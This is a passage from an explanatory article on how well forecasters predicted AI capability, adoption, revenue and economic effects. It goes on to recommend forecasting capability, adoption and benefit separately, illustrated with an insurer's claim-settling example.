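| METR horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue (top forecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
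| Effect on national output and jobs (most forecasters) | Not large by now | Not large |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasters therefore underestimated capability and use, but most were right about the wider economy. The four-part formula suggests why. If AI helped with 5.7% of tasks and saved 30% of their labour cost, and labour was 60% of all costs, productivity rose by about 1% in total. Forecasters were wrong about use by nearly half, but an error of that size would change the estimate of national output by only about 0.3%.

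Todd's scoring is weaker evidence of a general bias than the length of the list suggests, because many of the misses have the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, which Todd acknowledges affected his own forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different set of predictions and found the median close to the result on most tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Forecasters may have already adjusted to the faster pace, so progress over the next 18 months may not beat expectations again.

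### Why revenue is a poor measure of benefit

Customers usually stop paying for a product they don't use, so revenue is a fairly good sign that they are using AI, but a much poorer sign of how much they benefit from it. If two firms each pay an AI company $1 million, the company earns the same from both, even if one firm saves $3 million of staff time and the other runs a trial that saves $400,000.

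Revenue can overstate the benefit when firms buy AI to experiment or because their competitors have bought it. It can also understate the benefit, because revenue falls when prices drop faster than use grows, and because free users bring in hardly any revenue.

The revenue figures also need care. They are normally annualised, meaning a recent month's sales are multiplied by twelve. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an unusually fast path to very capable AI, projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion by September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion, so the scenario was seriously too low, even though many readers had considered it too bullish. But even $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

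Renewals are better evidence of benefit than first purchases, because a firm that has used AI for a year has some idea of what it is worth. It is better still to count something the customer wanted, such as claims settled or houses finished, and compare that count with everything the firm spent to produce it.

### Making a forecast in three parts

The safest approach is to forecast capability, adoption and benefit separately, each conditional on the one before. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a car claim. Assessing the damage takes two days, and waiting for a garage takes the other eight. A forecaster expects that AI will be able to assess 80% of claims instantly by 2028, and that the insurer will use it for 40% of those by 2029. The average claim would then take 9.4 days. Even with perfect AI and full adoption it would take eight, so the main limit on the benefit to customers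 is the wait for a garage. The main limit on savings in the insurer's wage bill may well be adoption, since the same AI could replace much of the assessors' work.

Each part then needs an indicator that could show it to be wrong.

| Part of the forecast | What to watch | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success on realistic tasks at the reliability customers need | Scores on tests with easily checked answers |
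| Adoption | Share of working hours and of finished tasks that involve AI | Number of people who have tried it |
| Benefit | Accepted results per dollar and per hour, including repairs | Revenue, or the amount of text and code produced |
| Limiting step | Length of the queue in front of it | Speed of the steps around it |

A forecaster should also avoid counting the same delay twice. Acemoglu's 23% already refers to what firms could profitably automate over ten years, and a survey date for full automation already includes the time people need to adopt AI. Adding a lag based on the history of electricity to either would make the forecast of AI's impact too late.

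Which part of a forecast matters most depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base safety and security measures on what AI can do, while help for workers can follow observed changes in jobs and productivity. They also suggest that planners choose in advance which events would make them drop an assumption, such as AI completing a software project of several weeks by itself. If METR's trend continues, models will complete 80-hour tasks (two working weeks) half the time by about May 2027. A planner who still expects slow progress should decide before then what to do if that happens.
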